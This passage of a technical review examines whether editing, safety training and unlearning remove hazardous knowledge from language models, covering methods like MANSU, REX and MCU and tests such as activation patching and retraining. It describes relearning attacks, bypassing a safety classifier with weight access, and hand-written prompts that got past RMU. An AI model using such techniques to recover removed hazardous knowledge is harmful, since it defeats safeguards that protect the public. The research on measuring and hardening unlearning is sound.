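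The effect was also inconsistent across models and languages. Dong and colleagues made ten edits in a row to each model and counted both unsafe and repetitive responses as failures. Failures fell steadily only in Llama2-7B. When they edited in English and tested in eight other languages, most models gained little protection. If a model refuses a question in English but answers it correctly in Hindi, the edit can't have removed the answer. The researchers measured the safety of responses but not their accuracy, so they did not establish how much usable information remained.

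*Adaptive Detoxification* shows most clearly that a model can respond more safely without losing any knowledge. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) copied one matrix and edited only the copy. A classifier inside the model sends prompts that look harmful through the edited copy and all others through the original matrix. Llama-3-8B-Instruct then responded safely to about 98.6% of new attacks, although it still contained all its original weights. Anyone with access to the weights could bypass the classifier and use the original model.

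This design also avoids a serious side effect of DINM. The same model edited with DINM responded safely to 99.4% of new attacks, but its answers to harmless requests scored only 3.9 out of 100 for similarity to the original answers. With the separate copy, the score was 95.4.

### Unlearning one block at a time

In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues (2025) propose a method that targets hazardous knowledge itself. They argue that ordinary unlearning changes a few "cover layers", which block the unwanted answer but leave the underlying knowledge intact.

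Unlearning could suppress a hazardous answer but leave intact some of the weights that produce it. Suppose the score for the answer is a × b, where a comes from an earlier layer and b from a later one, and both start at 1. If unlearning quickly pushes b to 0, the answer disappears. The gradient of the score with respect to a equals b, so it is also 0 and training stops changing a. Restoring b then brings the answer back.

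The researchers' solution is to stop the other layers from doing the work:

1. They first run ordinary unlearning on the whole model.
2. They measure how strongly each layer's weights affect the loss on the hazardous answers, which they call its *knowledge density*, and select the groups of layers, or blocks, with the highest values.
3. They put a selected block into a copy of the original model, freeze everything else, and run unlearning again. In the example, b is back at 1 and can't change, so only a can lower the score.
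4. They return the block to the unlearned model.

This lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's WMDP score from 65.6% to 29.2%. After the researchers retrained the model on some of the hazardous questions, it scored 38.8% on the others. Five other unlearning methods initially lowered the score to similar levels, between 26.2% and 35.6%, but it rose to between 52.2% and 66.8% after the same retraining. Without the reinsertion step, the score returned to 62.4%.

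Random birth dates are a cleaner test, because learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model guess another's. Llama's accuracy fell from 99.3% to 36.9% and rose to only 43.9% after retraining, while the other methods ended between 73.8% and 88.5%. The advantage did not fully carry over to Zephyr-7B, where retraining raised accuracy from 26.8% to 47.1%, slightly above the 46.5% for one of the standard methods.

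These results suggest that block reinsertion overwrites more of the knowledge than ordinary unlearning does, at least in Llama, although some of it still came back after retraining. The outcome also depended heavily on how the researchers divided the model. On questions about the dates of historical events, accuracy after retraining ranged from 15.2% to 50.0% as the number of blocks and the share selected varied.

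The "knowledge density" measurement that guides the method does not necessarily show where the model stores knowledge. A large gradient means that changing a layer's weights would affect the answer, which could be because the layer stores the answer or because it helps to express it. The gradients were largest in the last two layers, which the researchers excluded because they suspected that these layers help to express answers rather than store them.

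### Edits that survive compression

Developers often compress a model before releasing it, which can accidentally undo unlearning. A common 4-bit format stores each weight as one of 16 levels. If the levels were 0, 1, 2 and so on, and unlearning moved a weight from 1 to 1.3, compression would round it back to 1.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, calculate that unlearning spread over all 8 billion weights of a Llama model can change each weight by only about 0.000002 without doing too much damage elsewhere. This is far smaller than the smallest gap between the levels to which weights are rounded, about 0.00084. Their method, MANSU, therefore concentrates the changes in ten MLP layers, selected by estimating how much the connections into each affect answers to hazardous questions. It trains against those answers while protecting the weights that matter most for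 other text, then enlarges any change too small to survive rounding.

The table shows WMDP scores before unlearning, after it, and after compression.

| Model and subject | Original | After MANSU | After compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 76.3% | 43.0% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chemistry | 53.3% | 33.3% | 30.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cybersecurity | 47.7% | 32.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, biology | 80.3% | 61.7% | 58.1% |
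| Qwen3-8B, chemistry | 56.0% | 30.7% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, cybersecurity | 53.7% | 49.7% | 46.4% |

The scores remained lower after compression, but several were not very low. Qwen still answered most of the biology questions correctly. The researchers conclude that compression amplifies the erasure, since every score fell a little further. However, they did not report compressed scores for the original models, and compression may lower any model's scores by a few points.

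MANSU's advantage also varied. On the biology questions, a standard method that trains the whole Llama model scored 44.3% before compression and 42.3% afterwards. Its MMLU score was 56.3%, compared with 57.3% for MANSU.

To show that the knowledge was gone and not just hidden, Sadhu and colleagues compared how much each connection in the selected layers affected the answer before (s) and after (s′) unlearning:

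divergence = Σ|s − s′| / Σ|s|

They interpret a value near 0 as an intact circuit and a value near or above 1 as a dismantled one. MANSU scored 1.143 for Llama on the biology questions. But an edit that only blocks a later step can also produce a high value. Suppose a connection delivers 4 to a later layer, which multiplies it by 1 and adds it to the answer's score, so the connection's effect is 4. If an edit changes the multiplier to 0, the effect is 0 and the divergence is 1, although the weights that produced the 4 are unchanged.

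MANSU overwrites weights, and the changes persist when the model is compressed by rounding, but neither result shows that the knowledge can't be recovered. Compression is a much easier test to pass than retraining, because it doesn't train the model to give hazardous answers again.

### Moving knowledge into parts that can be deleted

Jin and colleagues take the idea of removal literally. They work with mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight at a time, along with one that is always active. Their method, REX, has three main steps:

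1. They add eight new experts to each layer, copied from the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and weaken the originals.
2. They train the new experts on hazardous text and the original experts on general text, while teaching the router to send each kind of text to the right group.
3. They delete the new experts, then apply a light version of RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the activations hazardous text produces.

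Deleting experts from Qwen3.5 lowered its score on WMDP's biology questions from 83.2% to 32.4%, and its MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. Restoring them raised the WMDP score to 80.8%. The deletion therefore removed something the model needed to answer the questions, which might have been the facts themselves or a way of reaching facts stored elsewhere.

"Relocation" is a slightly misleading word for this process, because REX copies experts and trains the copies further without taking the knowledge out of the originals. It then weakens the originals and trains them without hazardous text, which is meant to make that knowledge fade. In a second model, Intern-S2, much of it remained. Deleting the new experts lowered the model's biology score from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting the same number of original experts at random left it at 78.9%, so the new experts did matter. But scrambling with RMU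 then lowered the score by about another 35 points, to 29.6%.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions with life-science material removed. The table compares REX with RMU used alone on the original models.

| Model | REX, before | REX, after | RMU alone, before | RMU alone, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 32.4% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Intern-S2 | 29.6% | 55.0% | 37.4% | 82.0% |
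| Gemma 4 | 33.6% | 41.3% | 29.2% | 60.8% |

RMU's scores returned most of the way to their original levels, although the training data had nothing to do with hazardous biology. This is strong evidence that RMU had hidden much of the knowledge. REX held up much better, but the tests differed. The researchers put REX's deleted experts back before fine-tuning and removed them again afterwards, so those experts could absorb changes related to hazardous topics. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have those experts. The comparison shows that a developer can continue training a model without bringing all the hazardous knowledge back into the public version, but it doesn't show that the public version would resist retraining by its users.

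### Do better results mean a better location?

Hase and colleagues found that causal tracing does not predict which layer is best to edit. This finding might not apply when researchers choose layers by their role in lookup, because both the method of choosing layers and the test of a successful edit are different. Hase and colleagues measured whether an edit changed the answer, and edits to almost any layer did. Guo, Syed and colleagues tested whether the model could still give the original answer in another format or after retraining.

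The location of the edit should matter more for that question. Suppose early layers write "basketball" into the residual stream. An edit could make a late layer change it to "golf", or make the early layers write "golf" instead, and either edit would pass Hase and colleagues' test. After the late edit, another late component can still read "basketball" when the question has a different format, whereas the early edit gives every later component the new answer.

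This argument depends on having found all the places where the model looks the fact up. Guo, Syed and colleagues noticed attention heads that also affected how the models represented an athlete's sport, but edited only MLP layers. For CounterFact, they still chose the lookup layers using effects on the final answer, so the choice wasn't fully independent of the approach they criticise. Training the whole model gave almost as much resistance to retraining, so the experiment doesn't show that finding the lookup layers was necessary.

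Sadhu and colleagues tested localisation more directly by replacing MANSU's selected layers with a random selection of the same size. After unlearning, the biology score was 50.0% with the random layers and 43.0% with the selected ones, while MMLU was 47.0% and 57.3% respectively. Editing the selected layers therefore worked better, at least compared with this one random selection. The selected layers also had a better divergence score, but that score measures change in the layers that only the full method was designed to edit.

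However, the two teams' methods select very different layers in similar models. The lookup layers for athletes in Llama-3-8B were between layers 2 and 8 of 32, while MANSU's five highest-ranked layers for hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B were 30, 14, 31, 19 and 29. Models may store athletes' sports and hazardous biology in different places, but the methods are also designed to find different things. MANSU ranks layers by their effect on the answer, an approach that Guo, Syed and colleagues found tends to select the components that express a fact. These results can't show which explanation is right, because the lookup experiments used only harmless facts. Comparing early and late layers on the same hazardous questions, with the same training and recovery attempts, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

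## How can the storage claim be tested?

To test whether a stored fact has changed, researchers try to recover the old fact from the *treated* model, meaning a model after an edit, safety training or unlearning. They may appear to recover a fact that the weights don't hold (a false positive) or fail to recover one that they do (a false negative). The least demanding tests examine only the model's answers, while the most demanding tests change its weights and can support stronger claims about storage.

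### Asking differently and reading the activations

The simplest test is to change the question's wording, language or format, or to ask negated and multi-step versions of it. If the old answer returns and the prompt didn't supply it, the weights probably still hold it. As in the tests of edited facts, prompts that name the answer, lucky guesses and related facts can cause false positives, so researchers should ask a reference model the same questions.

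False negatives are harder to avoid, because nobody can try every prompt. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) gives the example of RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations. RMU resisted many automated attacks, but prompts that people wrote by hand still got past it.

A probe, a classifier trained on activations, can find a fact that the model retrieves but doesn't state. But it can also give the right answer without detecting that fact. For example, a probe for a person's mother tongue might detect only which country the name is common in. It would then do just as well on the activations of a reference model, so the probe's score on that model is the right baseline.

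Probes miss facts in the weights that the model doesn't retrieve for the given prompt. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models were not very accurate, even though prompts could still extract the knowledge.

### Copying activations into another model

Activation patching checks whether the rest of a model can use the information in a vector, which a probe can't show. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, built a measure on this idea, the Unlearning Depth Score. It needs three models:

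- The **full model** learned everything, including the facts to forget.
- The **retain model** learned everything except those facts, so it serves as the reference model.
- The **unlearned model** is the full model after unlearning.

The researchers give each model a question with its correct answer, and look at the positions where the model predicts the important words, such as an author's name. They first copy the retain model's residual stream at those positions into the full model, one layer at a time. For each layer l, they measure how much this lowers the log-probability of the right words:

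Δ_retain(l) = log P(answer, full model) − log P(answer, after copying layer l)

A large drop means that the full model's vectors carry something at that layer that the retain model's vectors lack. The researchers then repeat the procedure with the unlearned model's vectors, which gives Δ_unlearned(l). The share erased at each layer is

e(l) = Δ_unlearned(l) / Δ_retain(l), limited to the range 0 to 1

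The final score is the average of e(l), weighted by Δ_retain(l), over the layers where Δ_retain(l) is above 0.05. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and a score of 1 means the unlearned model's vectors are as unhelpful as the retain model's.

Suppose that two layers matter, with Δ_retain of 2 and 1, and that Δ_unlearned is 0.5 and 1. The shares erased are 0.25 and 1, so the score is

(2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / (2 + 1) = 0.5

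Lee and colleagues tested the score on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors whom models learn about through fine-tuning. It was the best of 20 measures at separating 30 models that had learned the facts from 30 that had not, with an AUC of 0.971 (1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is guessing). A model trained to answer "I don't know" had an average score of only 0.076, so it still had most of the knowledge.

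In one example, the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, suggesting that the fact was largely gone, but the Unlearning Depth Score was 0.209. Unlearning had apparently distorted the vectors so that the logit lens could no longer decode the fact, but the later layers of the full model could still use them.

The score can't distinguish clean erasure from damage, because it can't exceed 1 however badly unlearning has scrambled the vectors. The choice of recipient, the model that receives the copied vectors, may also be a problem.

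### When the recipient already knows the fact

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, point out that in causal tracing, the model receiving the copied vector already stores the fact. If the vector brings back "Seattle", it may have contained the answer, or only a cue that the model's later layers used to complete the fact.

To rule this out, they copied vectors into a recipient model that had never learned the facts. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU and another on TOFU without 5% of its authors. The second model predicted 61% of the tokens in the missing answers when given the correct words before each one, presumably because many of those tokens are ordinary words. Copying in a single vector from the first model at the position of the next token raised its accuracy to 100%. The recipient could not have supplied the missing facts, so the vector must have carried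 them.

Kim and colleagues don't discuss the Unlearning Depth Score, but the same problem could affect it because its recipient is the full model. The method replaces vectors only where the model predicts the answer, so later attention layers can still use the full model's own vectors for the rest of the question.

The comparison with the retain model removes part of this problem. If the full model can complete the fact even with the retain model's vector, Δ_retain is small and the layer has little or no weight. But the unlearned model's vector might carry only the cue "author number 7", which the full model then uses to look up the name. The retain model was not trained on this author, so its vector lacks even the cue. The score would then be close to 0, as if the fact were intact, although the unlearned model could have lost the name.

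A better test would copy the unlearned model's vectors into the retain model, which never learned the fact. If the right name appears, the unlearned model must have retrieved it. Kim and colleagues came close to this test, but they took their vectors from a model before unlearning. Using the retain model would produce more false negatives, because it might not be able to use a distorted vector that the full model can. Both recipients are therefore worth trying, but a recovery in the retain model is stronger evidence.

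### Putting weights back

Researchers can also restore some of the original weights and check whether the old answer returns. When Hong and colleagues restored only the value vectors, this brought back almost nothing. If an answer does return, the restored weights may have either supplied the fact or removed an obstacle to recalling it.

To separate these explanations, researchers could put the restored weights into a reference model as a control. If the reference model also gives the old answer, the restored weights supplied the fact. If only the treated model gives the answer, its other weights must have contributed something that the reference model lacks. The two models need a common origin, since weights from one network generally don't work in another that was trained separately.

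Restoring original weights can miss a stored fact when two obstacles block it and researchers remove only one. It is also hard to know which weights to restore, although parameter decomposition may eventually help. Switching off the edited weights, as Holmov and colleagues did, avoids reintroducing any of the original weights.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

A fact may be in the weights even though the model no longer retrieves it for any prompt that researchers have tried. Retraining is the best available test for this case. Deeb and Roger base it on a strict definition of removal. Suppose that a model has forgotten whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been different, the weights after unlearning should have been the same, apart from random variation in training. In symbols, removal requires

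I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here θ is the original weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer. I is mutual information, which is zero when knowing the weights doesn't help predict the answer.

Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so the researchers estimate it with a retraining test. They divide the facts to forget into two sets, T and V, and make the model unlearn both. They then fine-tune it on T and test it on V.

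If unlearning taught the model a general habit of withholding these facts, training it to state the facts in T may also lead it to state those in V. But the facts in T must not reveal the facts in V, in the way that facts about the Louvre can reveal where Paris is. Training on T should therefore not raise the score on V for a model that never learned either set.

Deeb and Roger used four datasets, mainly with Llama 3 8B. The recovery rate in the table is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining.

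| Dataset | Where the model learned it | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Years of major 20th-century events | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| MMLU, grouped into subjects with little overlap | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| WMDP, with overlapping questions removed | Pretraining | At least 88% |
| Random birth years of invented people | Fine-tuning | Below 35% with two methods, high with RMU |

The three unlearning methods were RMU, Gradient Difference and training on randomly chosen wrong answers. The researchers made the models unlearn facts written as ordinary text, but retrained and tested them with multiple-choice questions. They also set the strength of unlearning so that each model kept at least 95% of its accuracy on other knowledge. When they instead applied RMU so heavily that this accuracy fell to 25%, retraining still brought back many of the event dates.

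For the birth years, they also checked that T and V were independent. A model that had never learned any of the birth years scored at most 31.2% on V after training on T, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They then tested the method on a model that they knew still contained the facts. They taught it random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to unlearn some of the birth years while keeping others. Accuracy on the unlearned ones fell to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test can therefore find stored facts even when a model outputs some birth years but not others, at least in this artificial case.

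### What later work has found

Several later studies also recovered facts by retraining. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) retrained unlearned models on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 0% after unlearning but, in the worst case, exceeded 60% after retraining on 10% of the facts. Even retraining on harmless data brought back knowledge in most of the models.

*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) examined a simplified setting in which the items to forget are logical clauses. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses could bring back an erased one, and the weights consistently moved back along the direction in which erasure had moved them. This suggests that the fine-tuning partly reversed the erasure rather than restoring the clause through random drift.

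*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related explanation for language models. The researchers found that unlearning mostly changes activations along a few directions that many examples share, and that retraining easily reverses those changes. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), therefore concentrates on less shared directions. They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, which originally scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions in WMDP.

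| Method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% |

MLP Breaking pushes the outputs of MLP layers away from their original directions, and CIR removes widely shared directions from each training update. MCU helped very little when the researchers added it to RMU alone, but the combination in the last row resisted retraining well. The model's MMLU score fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%, so general damage doesn't explain the result.

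But resistance to retraining doesn't show that the knowledge has been erased. In Xiao and colleagues' theory, changes along less shared directions are slow to reverse with limited retraining, so the knowledge would be hard to recover this way even if the weights still held it. Someone who designs an unlearning method to pass the retraining test therefore needs to try other ways of recovering the facts.

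Retraining can also produce false positives. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found patterns in TOFU that link the facts a model is meant to forget with those it is meant to keep. Training on the facts to keep may therefore teach a model some of the facts it was meant to forget, even if it has never seen them.

Retraining can also produce a false positive by repairing a damaged model. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), running training in reverse had badly damaged Zephyr-7B. Retraining raised its score on the forgotten topic by 16.5 percentage points, but its general accuracy also rose from 26.3% to 54.5%. Much of the apparent recovery therefore came from the model regaining its ability to answer questions. Three damaged versions of Llama-3.1-8B stayed broken and recovered at most 1.2 points. That is not good evidence of erasure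 either, because a broken model can score poorly even if it still stores the knowledge.

Retraining might even destroy the knowledge it is meant to reveal. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly damaged its knowledge of earlier ones, while fine-tuning on individuals it already knew did not. If unlearning has really removed the facts in T, they are new to the treated model but not to the original, so the same retraining could do more damage to the treated model. Researchers can reduce this risk by mixing in familiar examples and testing the model on facts it was never meant to forget.

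### Measuring recovery against a reference model

The plain recovery rate also counts answers that a reference model would get right. *Normalised recovery* corrects for this:

normalised recovery = (treated − reference) / (original − reference)

All three terms are accuracies on V after the same retraining. Suppose that the original model scores 80%, the reference model 30% and the treated model 70%. Normalised recovery is

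(70 − 30) / (80 − 30) = 80%

The plain ratio would be 70 / 80 = 87.5%. The difference matters more when the treated model recovers little knowledge. A treated model that scores 30% does no better than the reference model, but its plain ratio is 37.5%.

In Deeb and Roger's birth-year test, two of the methods had a plain recovery rate below 35%. If the original model scored 100%, the unlearned models also scored below 35%. Recovery normalised against their control score of 31.2% was below 6%, so in this test the models were almost indistinguishable from one that never learned the birth years.

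The result can also depend heavily on the reference score. If a reference model scored 25% on the WMDP cybersecurity questions, the figures from Xiao and colleagues would imply a normalised recovery of about 91% for RMU and 20% for their most resistant method. If it scored 30%, the recoveries would be 89% and 6%. (Both calculations use the original model's score without retraining.) The conclusion about RMU hardly changes, but supporting the claim that a fifth of the knowledge came back with the most resistant method requires measuring the reference score.

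Testing the storage claim for facts from pretraining means training a model without them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) did this by filtering the pretraining data of open-weight models. It aimed to build safeguards that are hard to remove, but a filtered model can also serve as the baseline for a model trained the same way on unfiltered data.

However, the filter has to be accurate. If it misses relevant documents, the reference model will have been trained on some of the facts and its score will be too high. In the invented example, raising the reference score from 30% to 50% would lower normalised recovery from 80% to 67%. If the filter also removes harmless material on related subjects, the reference score may be too low, and the treated model will appear to have recovered more than it has.

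### Why planted facts can be misleading

Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so researchers often add invented facts to a finished model by fine-tuning it. They can then make a reference model cheaply by leaving those facts out of the fine-tuning data. *PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU and MUSE, two common benchmarks, test only knowledge that models gained through fine-tuning.

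Facts from fine-tuning seem easier to remove. The birth years were the only facts that Deeb and Roger often failed to recover, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) tested this more directly in models that process both images and text, comparing real faces with invented identities, and real landmarks with fictitious ones that fine-tuning had added. During unlearning, performance on the invented material collapsed much more quickly.

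An unlearning method could look better when tested on planted facts than it would on hazardous facts from pretraining, for at least two possible reasons. Invented facts have few connections to the model's other knowledge, and running training in reverse may just undo the recent fine-tuning.

In *Editing as Unlearning* (2025), editing methods seemed to work better on pretrained knowledge, while basic unlearning methods worked better on fine-tuned knowledge. A benchmark made only of facts planted by fine-tuning could therefore favour unlearning, even if editing works better in practice. However, the editing methods ROME and MEMIT sometimes left the model unusable in those experiments.

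Obscure real facts are a useful alternative. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) built a dataset about subjects such as the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa, which models learn about in pretraining but have fewer connections than famous subjects. These facts are more realistic, but a suitable reference model would again need separate pretraining.

This also limits the evidence for the patching methods, because both the Unlearning Depth Score and the experiment with a recipient that never learned the facts relied on TOFU.

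### A proposed experiment

The experiment proposed below would test whether an edit changes what a safety-trained model stores, including facts the model refuses to state. The numbers are illustrative.

Researchers would make two copies of a partly pretrained model, a base model and a reference model. They would continue pretraining both on the same text, except that only the base model would see 1,600 invented product codenames, scattered through ordinary documents. This would bring the planted codenames closer to ordinary pretrained knowledge than a short fine-tuning run would. The shared starting point should also keep the two models similar enough for researchers to swap activations between them.

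Each codename should appear in many different sentences. When O'Neill and colleagues taught facts by repeating the same statement, models could often state a fact but not use it correctly. The gap between stating and using facts was 26–28 percentage points, and varied examples reduced it to 3–4. The codenames should be random, so that learning some doesn't make others easier to guess.

**Withholding and editing.** Safety training would teach the model to refuse requests for half the codenames. Editing would change half of the withheld codenames and half of the others, for example from "Heron" to "Falcon". This gives four groups of 400 facts and five versions of the model:

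1. the base model
2. the base model after safety training
3. the base model after editing
4. the base model after editing and then safety training
5. the base model after safety training and then editing

For each edited version of the model, researchers would make a control by editing randomly chosen layers, optimising those edits just as carefully and keeping the total size of the weight changes the same. If the control edits affect the old fact just as much, the original edit's effect isn't evidence that the layers it targeted store that fact.

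The reference model would go through the same safety training and editing. It could then store "Falcon" but would never have seen "Heron". The safety training should use only refusal examples, because DPO would also show the model a rejected answer containing the old codename.

To remove the refusals, researchers would retrain the models to state the 400 unedited codenames they had been trained to withhold, then ask for the 400 that had been both withheld and edited. If the models give the original codename, such as "Heron", the edit didn't change the association that refusal training had hidden. If they give the replacement, such as "Falcon", the edit changed what the models state once they stop refusing. The models might still store "Heron", so researchers would need further tests.

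To look for the old codenames, researchers would retrain each model on the original codenames for half of the 400 edited facts in a group and test it on the other half. With 200 questions, the 95% margin of error for each score is up to about 7 percentage points, so detecting small differences would require more facts or repeated runs.

This test may work less well for edits than for unlearning. Deeb and Roger expect retraining to fail when facts are hidden in separate parts of the network. Separate edits could have a similar effect, so reversing the edit for one product might not reverse it for another. Researchers should therefore also teach each model the old codename directly and count how many examples it needs. Deeb and Roger object that relearning speed usually has no reliable baseline, but the edited reference model would provide one.

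The table compares three possible outcomes. Under *suppression*, a term used more narrowly here than before, the model still retrieves "Heron", but a later step blocks it. Under *rerouting*, the weights still hold the old association, but the usual question no longer leads to it. Under *overwriting*, the edit has replaced every copy of the old association.

| Test | Suppression | Rerouting | Overwriting |
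|---|---|---|---|
| Ask in new ways | "Heron" sometimes returns | "Heron" returns if the question reaches the old association | "Heron" appears no more often than in the reference model |
| Copy activations into the reference model | "Heron" appears before the step that blocks it | "Heron" appears only for some unusual questions | "Heron" does not appear |
| Restore original weights | Restoring the later step is enough | Restoring the old route is enough | Only restoring weights that held the association works |
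| Retrain on other old codenames | High normalised recovery if the facts share a block | High normalised recovery if the facts share a route | Normalised recovery close to zero |
| Teach "Heron" again | Faster than in the reference model | Faster than in the reference model | As slow as in the reference model |
| Compare with edits at random layers | Similar recovery is possible | Similar recovery is possible | More recovery after the random edits, if the chosen layers held the fact |

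Results may be mixed. An edit could overwrite one copy of the association but leave another, and the old codename would then still appear in some tests. Safety training could also suppress a fact that the edit had partly overwritten. Comparing the two orders of training would show whether later safety training weakens the new answer, the old one or both.

Two checks would make the results easier to trust. Before testing any treated model, researchers should copy activations from the base model into the reference model and confirm that "Heron" appears. If it doesn't, the two models are too different for the patching test. Researchers should also repeat the edits on obscure real facts. There would be no equally clean reference model for those facts, but results very different from those for the planted codenames would suggest that the codenames were a poor substitute for real facts.

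### Why failing to recover a fact doesn't prove erasure

Recovering the knowledge once can refute a claim that it was erased, provided that the test didn't supply the answer. A failed attempt shows only that one method didn't work with the prompts, training settings and computing time used. These settings matter. Deeb and Roger tested a model that other researchers had protected against fine-tuning. After searching widely over learning rates and training lengths, they recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

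No number of failed retraining tests can prove that knowledge has been erased, as an extreme example shows. Suppose someone changes each birth year in a model by an amount calculated from the letters of the person's name with a complicated formula. Anyone who knows the formula can reverse the changes, so the weights still hold all the birth years. But retraining on some people's correct birth years would probably not restore the others, because the model would have to learn the formula. If each change were instead completely random and nobody kept a record, the original years would be gone, but the retraining test could give the same result.

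A failed recovery can still be good evidence if the test usually finds facts that are there. Suppose that we initially give a treated model a 50% chance of still storing a fact. If the test finds stored facts 90% of the time and has no false positives, then after a failure the chance falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 9%

Suppose a fact has a 50% chance of still being stored. If a test that detects 30% of stored facts and gives no false positives finds nothing, that chance falls only to 41%. Researchers can estimate a test's detection rate by hiding facts in other models and counting how many the test finds. Deeb and Roger hid facts this way by training separate halves of the network. The estimate is reliable only for similar kinds of hiding, and nobody knows how closely these resemble what editing or safety training does to a model.
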